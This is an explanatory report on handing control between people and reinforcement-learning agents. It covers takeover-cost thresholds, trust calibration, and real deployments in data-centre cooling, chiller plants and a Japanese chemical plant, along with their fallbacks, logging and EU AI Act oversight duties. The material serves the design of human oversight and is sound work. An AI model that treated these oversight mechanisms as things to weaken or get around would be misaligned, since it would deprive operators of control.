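# When it is safe to pass control between people and reinforcement-learning agents

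## Taking control from a learned agent: the setting and the decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Researchers have applied it to areas including driving, robot control, traffic control and games. Many of these agents run while a person watches and can take control. That person may be a driver, a factory operator, a pilot, or someone at a computer while software works through a task for her. In this report, "user" means any of these people.

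The user must repeatedly decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to leave the agent alone or take over. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes two extremes. A user who never takes over must accept whatever the agent does, including dangerous mistakes, while one who takes over all the time gets little use out of it. To find a balance, the user needs some idea of what the agent will do next and how well that will go.

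### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement-learning task proceeds in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a driving agent might be the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. The agent takes an action a, such as braking or changing lane. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and returns a number, the reward, that scores the step. The designers choose the rewards, and might give a small positive number for progress along the road and a large negative one for a crash. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

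The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network until it earns a high total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward one step later is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on.

Two quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same sum if the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on:

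Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | first state s, first action a]

E denotes the average over all the random outcomes that can follow. Q counts later rewards as well as the next one, so accelerating can earn more immediately and still have a lower Q than braking because it leads to a crash three seconds later. If braking has a Q of 50 in some state and accelerating has a Q of −20, the two actions differ in value by 70. A state like this, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome, is called a critical state. In most states on an empty road, the Q values are close together and the choice of action hardly matters.

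### Why a good policy still fails somewhere

Training raises a policy's average score, which can be very high even if the policy always fails in some rare situation. If a failure loses 100 points and an awkward road layout appears in one episode out of 10,000, a policy that fails there every time loses an average of 0.01 points per episode. Almost any other improvement would raise the score more than fixing that failure. The layout also rarely appears in training, so the network's behaviour there carries over from more common states and may or may not be any good. Because nobody wrote the policy as a set of rules, there is no list of the situations where it fails.

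Random testing finds these places slowly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not show which of those were more robust. These agents are old, but for any agent, gaining confidence that the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes.

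More recent agents show the same thing at higher failure rates. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents for four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and making a humanoid walk. They kept only agents that failed at least once and fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random starts. The four they tested failed 226, 164, 56 and 112 times. They also checked that the hardest starting conditions were solvable, so the failures came from the agents' actions.

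How the failures are distributed matters more to a user than how many there are. Lin and colleagues mapped them in three of the tasks, for agents trained with several different algorithms. Many failures clustered around the starting conditions that make the task hardest, roughly where one would expect them, and these clusters recurred across algorithms. Other failures were isolated points away from the hard region. A person could plausibly learn to watch for a cluster ("it struggles when the pole is already moving fast"), but it is hard to see how she could learn to anticipate the isolated failures.

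Common sense about which starts are difficult helps testers find failures. In the pole task, trying the starts expected to be hardest first turned up a failure after about 63 tests on average, against 492 for random testing. Such expectations can easily be somewhat wrong, however. For the car in the valley, Lin and colleagues expected the worst starts to be at the bottom, near position −0.5, with no speed, but the failures clustered nearer −0.3. Testing based on their guess still found a failure in 444 tests, compared with 2,177 for random testing and 96 for a rival method that followed the reward signal.

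Scores give little warning of failure. In the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so that reward doesn't show whether a similar run would fail. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a case in which ranking agents by mean or median return put an agent with catastrophic failures ahead of one that had none. Those agents were under deliberate attack, so the case shows that averages can hide catastrophic failures but is little evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary operation.

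### How control passes

While the agent has control, it acts at every step and the user watches. A handover is any transfer of control between them, in either direction. In a takeover, the user takes control from the agent, and in a handback, she returns it. A handover request is a signal from the agent for the user to take control.

*Flip-Team* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person and an autonomous agent who share control. At each step, the user may try to take over and the agent may issue a request. If the user does nothing, the agent keeps control, even if it has issued a request. If she tries to take over, she gets control for certain after a request, and with some probability p without one. A system that relies on requests therefore needs a plan for when the user doesn't respond.

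A user who takes over on her own initiative has to see the trouble coming. If she waits for a request to take over, something in the system has to detect the trouble, and a policy that fails in an unlisted corner case may well give no sign that it has reached one.

At any moment she can take over or leave the agent alone, and either choice can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. Whether she chose correctly depends on the odds at the time, not on how things turned out. If the agent had a one-in-five chance of crashing and taking over had little downside, the takeover was needed, even though the agent would have coped four times out of five.

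### The termination decision process

The ingredients above, together with the distribution of starting states, make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) adds a person who can stop the agent, and calls the result a termination Markov decision process. Its examples include passengers in autonomous vehicles and operators who oversee data-centre cooling. Each action in each state has a hidden cost. The observer keeps a running tally C of these costs and stops the agent at a given step with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − C)), where b sets her starting patience. For example, if b = 4, she has about a 2% chance of stopping the agent at a step when her tally is 0, and a 50% chance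 when it is 4. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can lower the tally and make a stop less likely. A stop ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. The agent never sees the tally and has to learn it from when the observer stops it.

Menkes and colleagues kept the name and changed the problem. Their user has no part in training. She faces a finished agent and has to operate it. To the usual ingredients they add four more:

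- the takeover cost c, which the user incurs each time she takes over
- the takeover length h, the number of steps for which she then has control
- a fixed human policy, by which she acts during those steps
- a fixed agent policy, by which the agent acts at all other times

At each step the user sees the state and may take over. If she does, c is subtracted from the total, her policy runs for h steps, and control then returns to the agent.

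Neither the agent's policy nor the user's needs to be good. The agent may have learned from too little data, or in a simulator that differs from the real world. The user may find the problem too complex or see only part of it. Menkes and colleagues also allow for the case in which both act perfectly by different standards, because designers find it hard to write a reward that matches what people want. In that case, the agent's Q values can't be used to decide when the user should step in, because they add up rewards that don't match what the user wants. The gain from stepping in has to be measured by the user's standard instead.

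The model simplifies by assuming that a takeover happens at once, control returns to the agent automatically after h steps, the user never gets tired or out of practice, and the agent never makes a request. A single number, c, represents all the downsides of taking over (effort, delay, lost performance). Penalizing interruptions is fairly common, though. *UniIntervene* (2026), a method for training robots to handle objects, also subtracts a penalty for interventions from the reward.

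### When taking over pays

Menkes and colleagues leave finding the best takeover policy to future work. They note that existing methods could find it if all the quantities were known, but the agent's policy usually isn't. The simplest version of the takeover policy can be derived from their definitions in a few lines.

Take a user in state s who is considering a single takeover. Let L(s) be the future reward that she can expect if she leaves the agent alone, which is just V(s) for the agent's policy. Let T(s) be what she can expect if she takes over, before the takeover cost. She collects rewards under her own policy for h steps and then hands back in whatever state sₕ she has reached:

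T(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹Rₕ + γʰL(sₕ)]

Taking over is worth T(s) − c and leaving the agent alone is worth L(s). She should therefore take over when

T(s) − L(s) > c

that is, when her expected gain over the agent exceeds the cost of taking over.

When the user takes over for one step (h = 1), the gain is the Q value of her action minus the Q value of the agent's, which cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst actions in that state. If all actions there are worth about the same, no one-step takeover can be worthwhile, however badly the agent acts. Menkes and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that keeps changing lanes for no reason on an empty road. This is plainly suboptimal, but it affects neither journey time nor safety, so a sensible user does not take over.

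If she can also take over later, leaving the agent in control becomes more attractive, because she keeps the choice open. Let W(s) denote the value of state s to a user who decides perfectly from now on. W(s) is the larger of the expected value of R₁ + γW(s₁) if the agent keeps control for one more step, and the expected value of R₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹Rₕ + γʰW(sₕ), minus c, if she takes control. A user who sees possible trouble far ahead may do best to wait until she knows whether it will happen, if she will still have time to act then.

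All of this assumes that she knows L(s), but she doesn't. She has a fair idea of how she would drive the next few seconds herself, but she has to guess what the agent will do. She cannot read its policy from the weights of its neural network. *MILE* (2025), which presents a method for training robots from human interventions, notes that a robot usually acts without conveying its action first, because doing so is difficult and slow. Her mental model is her set of beliefs about what the agent will do and where it will fail. In *MILE*, the mental model is a second policy, the one the user believes the robot follows. The user becomes more likely to intervene as the value of her own intended action rises above the value she expects the robot's action to have.

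She has to apply this rule using only her mental model of the agent, so she takes over when her estimate of T(s) − L(s) exceeds c. That mental model affects both terms, because T(s) also includes what the agent does after she hands control back.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reaches a similar rule, with future costs in place of rewards. In its model, the advantage of human control must exceed a threshold equal to a cost term divided by the user's propensity to override. An alert user therefore takes over at a smaller advantage than a tired or trusting one. The paper also covers returning control to the agent. A user who already has control keeps it as long as human control remains advantageous after accounting for switching costs.

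*Q-OIL* (2026) compares the value of the agent's action with that of the best available action, both when people intervened and when they did not. The ratio of the two values was nearly identical in both cases. The interventions differed in the agent's progress over several steps, as people stepped in after the value of the state had levelled off or begun to fall.

This counts against any account in which users react to single bad actions, which seems to include the action-by-action comparison in *MILE*. It counts less against a rule that compares h steps of human control with letting the agent carry on. The action values in *Q-OIL* assume perfect play after the present step, so a robot that dithers loses almost nothing at any one step. Over many steps the losses add up, and T(s) − L(s) includes them. The running tally in the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues also builds up over time, so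 it probably describes real users better than a comparison of single actions does. Another possible explanation is that people are slow to notice bad behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a failure means a loss of 100 and a takeover means a loss of 4. If the user takes over, she fails 1% of the time, so her average loss is 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 5. If she leaves the agent in control and its chance of failing is p, her average loss is 100p. Taking over therefore gives the lower average loss when the agent's chance of failing is above 5%.

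Her choice depends on the chance that she believes in, and what it costs her depends on the true one.

| True chance of failure | Her belief | What she does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8% | takes over | 5 | 5 | needed takeover |
| 20% | 2% | leaves the agent alone | 20 | 5 | wrongly left alone, loses 15 |
| 1% | 8% | takes over | 5 | 1 | needless takeover, loses 4 |
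| 1% | 2% | leaves the agent alone | 1 | 1 | rightly left alone |

In the first row, she is badly wrong about the agent, but the error does no harm. A wrong belief does harm only when it and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so her picture of the agent only needs to be accurate enough to put each situation on the correct side.

The two errors differ in size and in how often she could make them. A needless takeover loses her at most 5, which happens when the agent would never have failed, whereas wrongly leaving the agent in control can lose her as much as 95. Suppose that the agent's true chance of failing is 20% in a tenth of all situations and 1% in the rest. A user who never takes over loses an avoidable 15 in one situation out of ten, or 1.5 per situation on average. A user who always takes over loses an avoidable 4 in the other nine, or 3.6 per situation on average.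 With these numbers, always taking over is worse than never taking over.

That ordering depends heavily on the price of failure. In general, if a failure costs F and the user's own chance of failing is q, taking over pays when

p > q + c/F

If the penalty for a failure is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 5% to 1.04%. As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches the user's own failure rate but never drops below it, because below that rate the agent is the safer driver.

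The threshold for handing control back is lower, because the user has already incurred the 4 for taking over. If holding control took no effort and handing it back lost her nothing, she should return it only when the agent's chance of failing is below her own 1%. Between 1% and 5%, whoever has control should keep it. In practice, holding control takes effort, which makes this range narrower.

Experience does little to correct a user's beliefs about how likely the agent is to fail, and it corrects overestimates even less than underestimates. A user who thinks a 20% chance of failure is 2% leaves the agent in control. Four times out of five nothing goes wrong, which seems to confirm her belief, but she learns something from the fifth. A user who thinks a 1% chance is 8% takes over every time, so she never sees the agent handle the situation and gets no evidence that she was wrong.

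### Appropriate trust

Research on older kinds of automation provides terms for these errors. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on work about trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means whether the user leaves the agent in control. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A user may have little trust in an agent and still be right to leave it in control, because the drawbacks of taking over would outweigh the benefits.

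Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is "distrust", though others, such as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, write "under-trust". Overtrust leads people to rely on automation where they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject help they could have used. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators refused to use automated controllers. These machines were conventional automation, not trained by reinforcement learning, so the pattern of human error carries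 over to learned agents but its frequency does not.

A user who can take over from an agent trusts it appropriately when her reliance matches its reliability, so she leaves it alone where it does well and takes over where it does not. The difficulty is knowing where it does well. Lee and See distinguish calibration from two other properties of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust follows a particular function of the automation, or the automation's capability at a particular moment.

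When a learned agent has a few bad regions, these last two matter far more than the others. The agent in the earlier example fails 20% of the time in a tenth of situations and 1% of the time elsewhere, which averages 2.9%. A user who believes the failure rate is 2.9% everywhere is perfectly calibrated to the agent as a whole. But she never takes over, because 2.9% is below her threshold of 5%, so she makes the same mistakes as a user with blind faith. Telling her the agent's overall reliability cannot help, because she already knows it. She needs to know which situations make up the bad tenth. Policy summaries, which are small sets of recorded episodes chosen to show how an agent behaves, aim to provide this. For the same reason, asking users how much they trust an agent is not enough to judge their calibration. As *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* observes,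 judging calibration directly takes independent evidence of how the system performs.

*Between map and maze*, a review of work on trust in healthcare AI, objects that talk of overtrust and undertrust presumes a right amount of trust for each system. The takeover rule partly supports this objection, because its threshold, q + c/F, depends on the user's own failure rate and what she loses by taking over. In the worked example, a novice who fails 10% of the time should take over only when the agent's chance of failing exceeds 14%, while the more skilled user should take over when it exceeds 5%. There is therefore a right amount of trust for a particular user in a particular situation, but not for the agent alone.

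## How takeover is arranged in working systems

In the termination model, the user can take control immediately, and the agent gets it back after a fixed number of steps. Engineers who deploy an agent must arrange these handovers themselves. They have to decide who monitors the agent, what triggers a handover, what condition the equipment is in afterwards, how the agent regains control, and who is responsible for the result.

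Some of the clearest accounts of takeover come from cooling plants and chemical processes. These change slowly, so an operator usually has minutes to decide, while a driver may have only seconds.

### Where learned agents are in control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began using a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators found that this took too much effort and asked whether they could get the energy savings without the work. By August 2018, the system controlled the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the chosen actions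 back to the data centre.

It is uncertain whether this system used reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) says it did, but Gamble and Gao do not use the term, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes the system for lack of a public primary source. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues call their algorithm similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's system also used reinforcement learning.

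Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that provides building-management systems, built an agent called BCOOLER to control chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. They tested it at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Over three months at each site, it used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these were field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

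An agent at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has gone from trial to routine use. It controls two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, which the plant makes for synthetic rubber. Operators used to work these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage them. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the agent, which ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022 and then, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the agent in March 2023. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later, undated account, quotes plant staff describing it as part of normal operations. Both accounts come from the vendor and a satisfied customer.

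In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its agents were running in Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the removal of acid gases and were still being evaluated in detail at the time, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. The data-centre company Equinix uses reinforcement learning to make small changes to airflow (Benitez, 2026, *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*). Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) confirms that operators increasingly use AI for cooling, but notes that the savings they report are not always comparable.

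*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed takeover procedure, though only for a simulated robot. An experienced operator, called the installer, stood ready to take over while the robot arm learned to fit windows into wall openings.

| | Google data centres (2018) | Two commercial sites (2022) | ENEOS chemical plant | Window robot (simulated, 2026) |
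| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who watches | site operators and monitoring software | Trane, the researchers and software checks | plant operators | one installer |
| What triggers a takeover | a broken safety limit or an operator's choice | a badly broken limit, no permissible action, or unease on either side | staff judgement | visible signs of trouble, such as a stalled window |
| What takes control | on-site rules | Trane's rule-based controller | the ordinary control system, with people on the valves | the installer |
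| How the agent gets control back | not described | an operator flips a switch | not described | automatically, when the installer lets go |

### Who watches, and how closely

Companies install these agents partly so that people can pay less attention. Google's operators wanted to stop entering settings, ENEOS Materials wanted to lighten its operators' workload, and Benitez lists freeing technicians for other work among the benefits at Equinix. Having someone check every action would defeat that purpose. At Google, software monitored the safety limits continuously, and a data-centre manager could follow the system and see its confidence level.

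People watched more closely during the building trials. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller to check that the agent was working properly and to learn how it saved energy. Some of the agent's better decisions looked wasteful. For example, it sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the rule-based controller would have. The towers used more power, but the colder water let the chillers run more efficiently, so the plant used less power overall.

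An operator has trouble forming a mental model of such an agent. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data so far, so what an operator learned about it one week might not hold the next. It also experimented on about 5% of its decisions, picking a promising action whose effects it could not predict confidently. An operator who saw an odd setting could not easily tell whether it was an experiment, a clever way to save energy or a mistake.

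During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the agent. The agent had not failed, but staff told Yokogawa that operators were nervous because it used the valves in ways they had not thought of. Under the takeover rule, an unfamiliar action is a reason to step in only if it raises the user's estimate of what will go wrong, and these operators had little to base an estimate on. They grew comfortable as the weeks passed without trouble.

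*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene effectively. The Yokkaichi operators had time because the process is slow, but they were short of information, and the phone calls suggest that they were also unsure of their authority. Even with a working stop button, a plant can lose minutes while someone asks permission to press it. Asking permission first caused no harm at Yokkaichi, but it would be dangerous in a faster process.

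### What makes control change hands

Either a person or software can trigger a takeover. In the building trials, software did so when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any action.

At each step, BCOOLER generated up to about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings, all within 59 limits on its actions. For each candidate, it predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the measurements covered by another 24 limits, such as water temperatures. Ten neural networks each made every prediction. Where they disagreed, the agent treated the prediction as uncertain and kept a wider margin from the limit. It discarded every candidate that it predicted would break a limit, then usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. If no candidates remained, it handed control to Trane's rules.

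This resembles a handover request, except that the agent did not have to wait for an answer, because its replacement was a program that was always ready.

Luo and colleagues found several times that the list of candidate actions was empty because of faulty limits, not trouble in the plant. The limits contradicted each other or ruled out actions that the rule-based controller took routinely. The facility managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Limits can also be missing, and no automatic trigger will fire when the agent breaks a limit that nobody wrote down. This is a good reason to keep a person's judgement as a separate trigger. In these trials, both Trane and the researchers could switch the agent off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

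Letting people take over on a feeling makes sense when takeovers do little harm. The agent used 9% and 13% less energy than the rules, so the rules used about 10% to 15% more than the agent, and this extra energy is the main downside of a takeover. A needless takeover that lasts a day adds perhaps a tenth to the day's cooling energy, whereas a failure could leave a clinic without cooling. In the threshold formula, q + c/F, the term c/F is then small, so the user should step in whenever she thinks the agent is even slightly more likely to fail than the rules.

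Taking over from the agent has greater drawbacks at Yokkaichi than at a cooling plant. Yokogawa reports that the agent cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, so returning to manual control would take about two-thirds more steam. It would also put operators back on a job they found heavy. They should therefore be slower to stop the agent than cooling-plant staff, if a failure would be equally bad.

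### What the takeover leaves behind

When operators of the two cooling systems took over from the agent, control passed to rules that were already installed. In the termination model, those rules are the human policy. The operators had to judge when the agent should stop, but they did not need the skill to run the plant by hand, as a driver who takes over from an agent needs to be able to drive.

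BCOOLER stayed within most of its limits about as often as the rule-based controller did, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. A user who hands over to the rule-based controller therefore still accepts its failure rate, which corresponds to q.

A new controller also starts with the system in whatever state the old one left it. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the rules, and they discarded the two hours of data after each handover so that neither controller would be judged on the other's effects. Some decisions also limit what the next controller can do for a while. To avoid wear, BCOOLER had to leave at least two hours between switching chillers on or off. If an agent has just shut down a chiller before a hot afternoon, taking over does not immediately restore the cooling.

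Google designed its cooling system to switch automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state if the agent broke a safety limit. The transfer was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. They do not explain what the neutral state was, but it cannot have meant turning the cooling off, because servers keep producing heat.

Stopping is the wrong response for many machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. Such a robot may need to make a controlled movement to a condition of minimum risk, and the right movement depends on the task. A robot holding a window by suction might safely freeze, but it must not let go.

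Yokkaichi's fallback is weaker than its staff suggest, because the normal control system could not manage the valves that the agent now controls. Staff told Yokogawa that if things go wrong, they can simply stop the agent and return to that system, and that the plant has separate safety instruments. But going back means people work the valves by hand, which takes experience, and the ENEOS Materials manager responsible for production technology named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe problems. Operators who no longer work the valves will presumably get worse at it. Staff also plan to keep the present version of the agent in reserve while they try a new one, which protects them against a fault in the new version but not against one that both versions share.

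At Fadhili, Yokogawa tied the agents into the plant's existing control system, so that the safety functions already in place would cover them too.

### How the agent gets control back

In the building trials, taking control from the agent, BCOOLER, was easier than returning it. BCOOLER began sending recommendations when it was ready, but they took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. After that, the software, Trane and the researchers could each end the agent's control. After a manual stop, only Trane could restore it, by flipping the switch again.

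This arrangement fits the takeover rule, which sets a higher safety standard for regaining control than for keeping it. A switch that stays off until someone turns it back on also gives people time to find out what went wrong. Luo and colleagues discovered some faults in their data only because the system had removed BCOOLER from control. If the agent had regained control automatically, it might have resumed with the same faulty sensor.

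Gamble and Gao explain how operators could leave AI control but not how they returned to it. Yokogawa does not describe how the Yokkaichi agent resumes control either.

Both companies describe how their agents first got control. At Yokkaichi, the agent first learned on a simulator. Operators then entered its proposed valve settings themselves, which let them compare its choices with their own. The agent moved the valves directly only after this stage. Google's advisory system served a similar purpose for two years. When Google let the agent act alone, it restricted the agent to a narrower operating range than the agent might have used, which gave up some savings, and planned to widen the range later. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to around 30%.

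It is hard to know when an agent is reliable enough to be given more freedom. Yokogawa reports that no problems occurred during the year-long test, and plant staff later put the agent's reliability at 100%. They may be right, but a year is too short to show it. If serious failures occur independently and at a constant rate, a year without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three a year. The 35-day trial alone rules out even less, since it is compatible with a failure about every 12 days.

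### A procedure in full

In the simulation by Jin and colleagues, a robot arm picks up a window half a metre square and fits it into an opening with two millimetres to spare on each side. The window can easily tilt and jam. Freeing it may take several coordinated movements, such as pulling back, turning slightly and trying again.

The installer watches through the same two cameras as the agent and receives the same data on the arm's position and movement. She takes over with a hand controller when the gap disappears on one side, the window stops moving, the suction grip becomes unstable, or the agent keeps retrying without progress. She may also take over, sparingly, to show the agent how to recover from a rare situation. She does not step in to correct actions that are only slightly inefficient, which is what the takeover rule would recommend.

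Every tenth of a second, the arm receives a command from either the agent or the installer, never a mix of the two. Mixing would be risky in this task because, if turning the window either left or right would free it, the average of the two movements would leave it stuck. Jin and colleagues raise this problem with policies that average over different recoveries, and it applies equally to averaging a person's command with an agent's.

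The agent plans ten commands at a time, enough for one second. A takeover in the middle of a plan works as follows:

1. The installer's command replaces the agent's at the next tenth of a second.
2. The software deletes the rest of the agent's plan.
3. The installer keeps control for as long as she needs.
4. After she lets go, the agent waits for the next one-second boundary, takes in the current camera images and makes a new plan.

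Deleting the old plan prevents the agent from continuing a movement that no longer makes sense after the installer has moved the window, but it can cause a delay of up to a second between her letting go and the agent's next plan.

Every tenth of a second, the software records what the cameras and position sensors showed, which command the arm carried out and what happened next. It also timestamps every takeover. From these records, Jin and colleagues calculated that the installer had control for 12 minutes of a three-hour training session when the window started on a rack, and for 15 minutes when it started on the ground.

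The agent was tested with takeovers and manual safety stops disabled, in 100 trials of each kind, and it seated the window every time. The installer could not step in, so her skill did not contribute to the score. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 96.3% to 100%, so a failure rate of 3% would still be consistent with the result.

A test without takeovers does not measure how well the agent and the user perform together. Measuring that would require trials in which the installer may intervene, with counts of the failures she catches, the failures she misses and her unnecessary takeovers. Jin and colleagues also used only one operator, so the signs she relied on may not work for others. They state that a physical version would need much more protection, including limits on force and speed, an emergency stop, guarding around the workspace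 and automatic detection of jams.

### What to record when control changes

When something goes wrong, investigators have to work out who was in control and why. A proper handover record therefore shows who had control before and after, when it changed, what information the decision was based on, and whether the recipient accepted control.

Logs should record both the command that the agent proposed and the one that the equipment carried out, because the two can differ. In the buildings, Trane's management system checked each of BCOOLER's actions and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. At Google, the local control system checked the agent's instructions against its own limits. A log entry stating only that the agent was in control does not show which command reached the pumps. The log should also cover some time before the handover. If a temperature limit is broken half an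 hour after the rules take over, the agent's last few decisions may be the cause.

The time of the change of control has to be precise enough for the process being controlled. A tenth of a second suits a robot arm, while the nearest minute might be enough for a chiller plant that receives new settings every five minutes.

The outcome alone does not show whether a takeover was right, so an investigator needs to see what the user saw, such as the readings on her screen, any warning and the agent's stated confidence. Her reason is also worth recording, even if it is only unease, because engineers will look for a fault in one place if a limit was broken and in another if she disliked the look of a setting. The window robot's log records this information well, because the installer saw the agent's observations and the software saved them.

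If a system doesn't record acceptance, a request for help can be mistaken for a handover. Suppose an agent asks for help, the user does not notice, and an accident follows. If the log shows only the time of the request, the user will appear to have been in control, although the agent never gave it up. It is worse if the agent stops acting once it has asked, because then nobody is in control. Flight instructors in the United States teach an exchange that prevents this. One pilot says "You have the controls," the other replies "I have the controls," and the first confirms it.

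When control passes to a program, acceptance means checking that the program is running and has current data. BCOOLER's switch gave the agent control only after the agent had signalled that it was ready and an operator had approved the handover.

### Who is answerable, and what European law requires

In their accounts, none of the operators says who is accountable for the agent's actions. Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators are always in control, but those operators controlled only the limits and whether the agent kept running. They did not choose its actions or approve each one. In the buildings, the researchers, Trane and the facility managers set the limits jointly, so if a missing limit had led to damage, it would have been hard to say which of them was at fault.

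The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides this responsibility for the systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
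- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last of these requires more than a switch that cuts the power, because some machines cannot safely stand still. The provider of such a machine has to work out in advance what a safe state is and how to reach it.

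Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Having to phone for permission to stop an agent would suggest that an operator lacks that authority, although the Act does not govern a plant in Japan. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not list changes of control among the events to log.

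These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety legislation.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover every agent that a person supervises. The Act exempts military systems, and cars come under separate rules. In critical infrastructure, the article applies to AI used as a safety component, meaning a part that directly protects people or equipment. An agent that adjusts a data centre's cooling to save energy probably does not count as one.

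## The view that users must be taught where the agent fails

When the operators at Yokkaichi were nervous about their agent, they had time to phone a colleague. A passenger in a self-driving car may have a second or two, which is too short to study an explanation. Menkes and colleagues doubt that a system can explain every state as it arises and expect the user to decide immediately whether to step in. Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues (2021), in *AutoPreview*, add that live explanations cannot protect a user who does not yet understand how the agent behaves. (The autopilot in their own experiment followed hand-written rules, so it was not a reinforcement-learning agent.)

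People who hold this view say that users must be taught an agent's weak regions before they deploy it. Handover is then safe, they argue, because users can recognise a weak region as the agent approaches it. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) call an effective summary of an agent's expected behaviour a key capability that intelligent systems lack. The most explicit argument is in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018).

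Huang and colleagues begin by noting that users usually get an overall statistic about an agent. A passenger may hear that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident, but not know which situations it still cannot handle. They trained two driving agents that looked almost equally good. The first crashed once in 700 steps on average and the second once in 640, but the second failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first had learned to handle.

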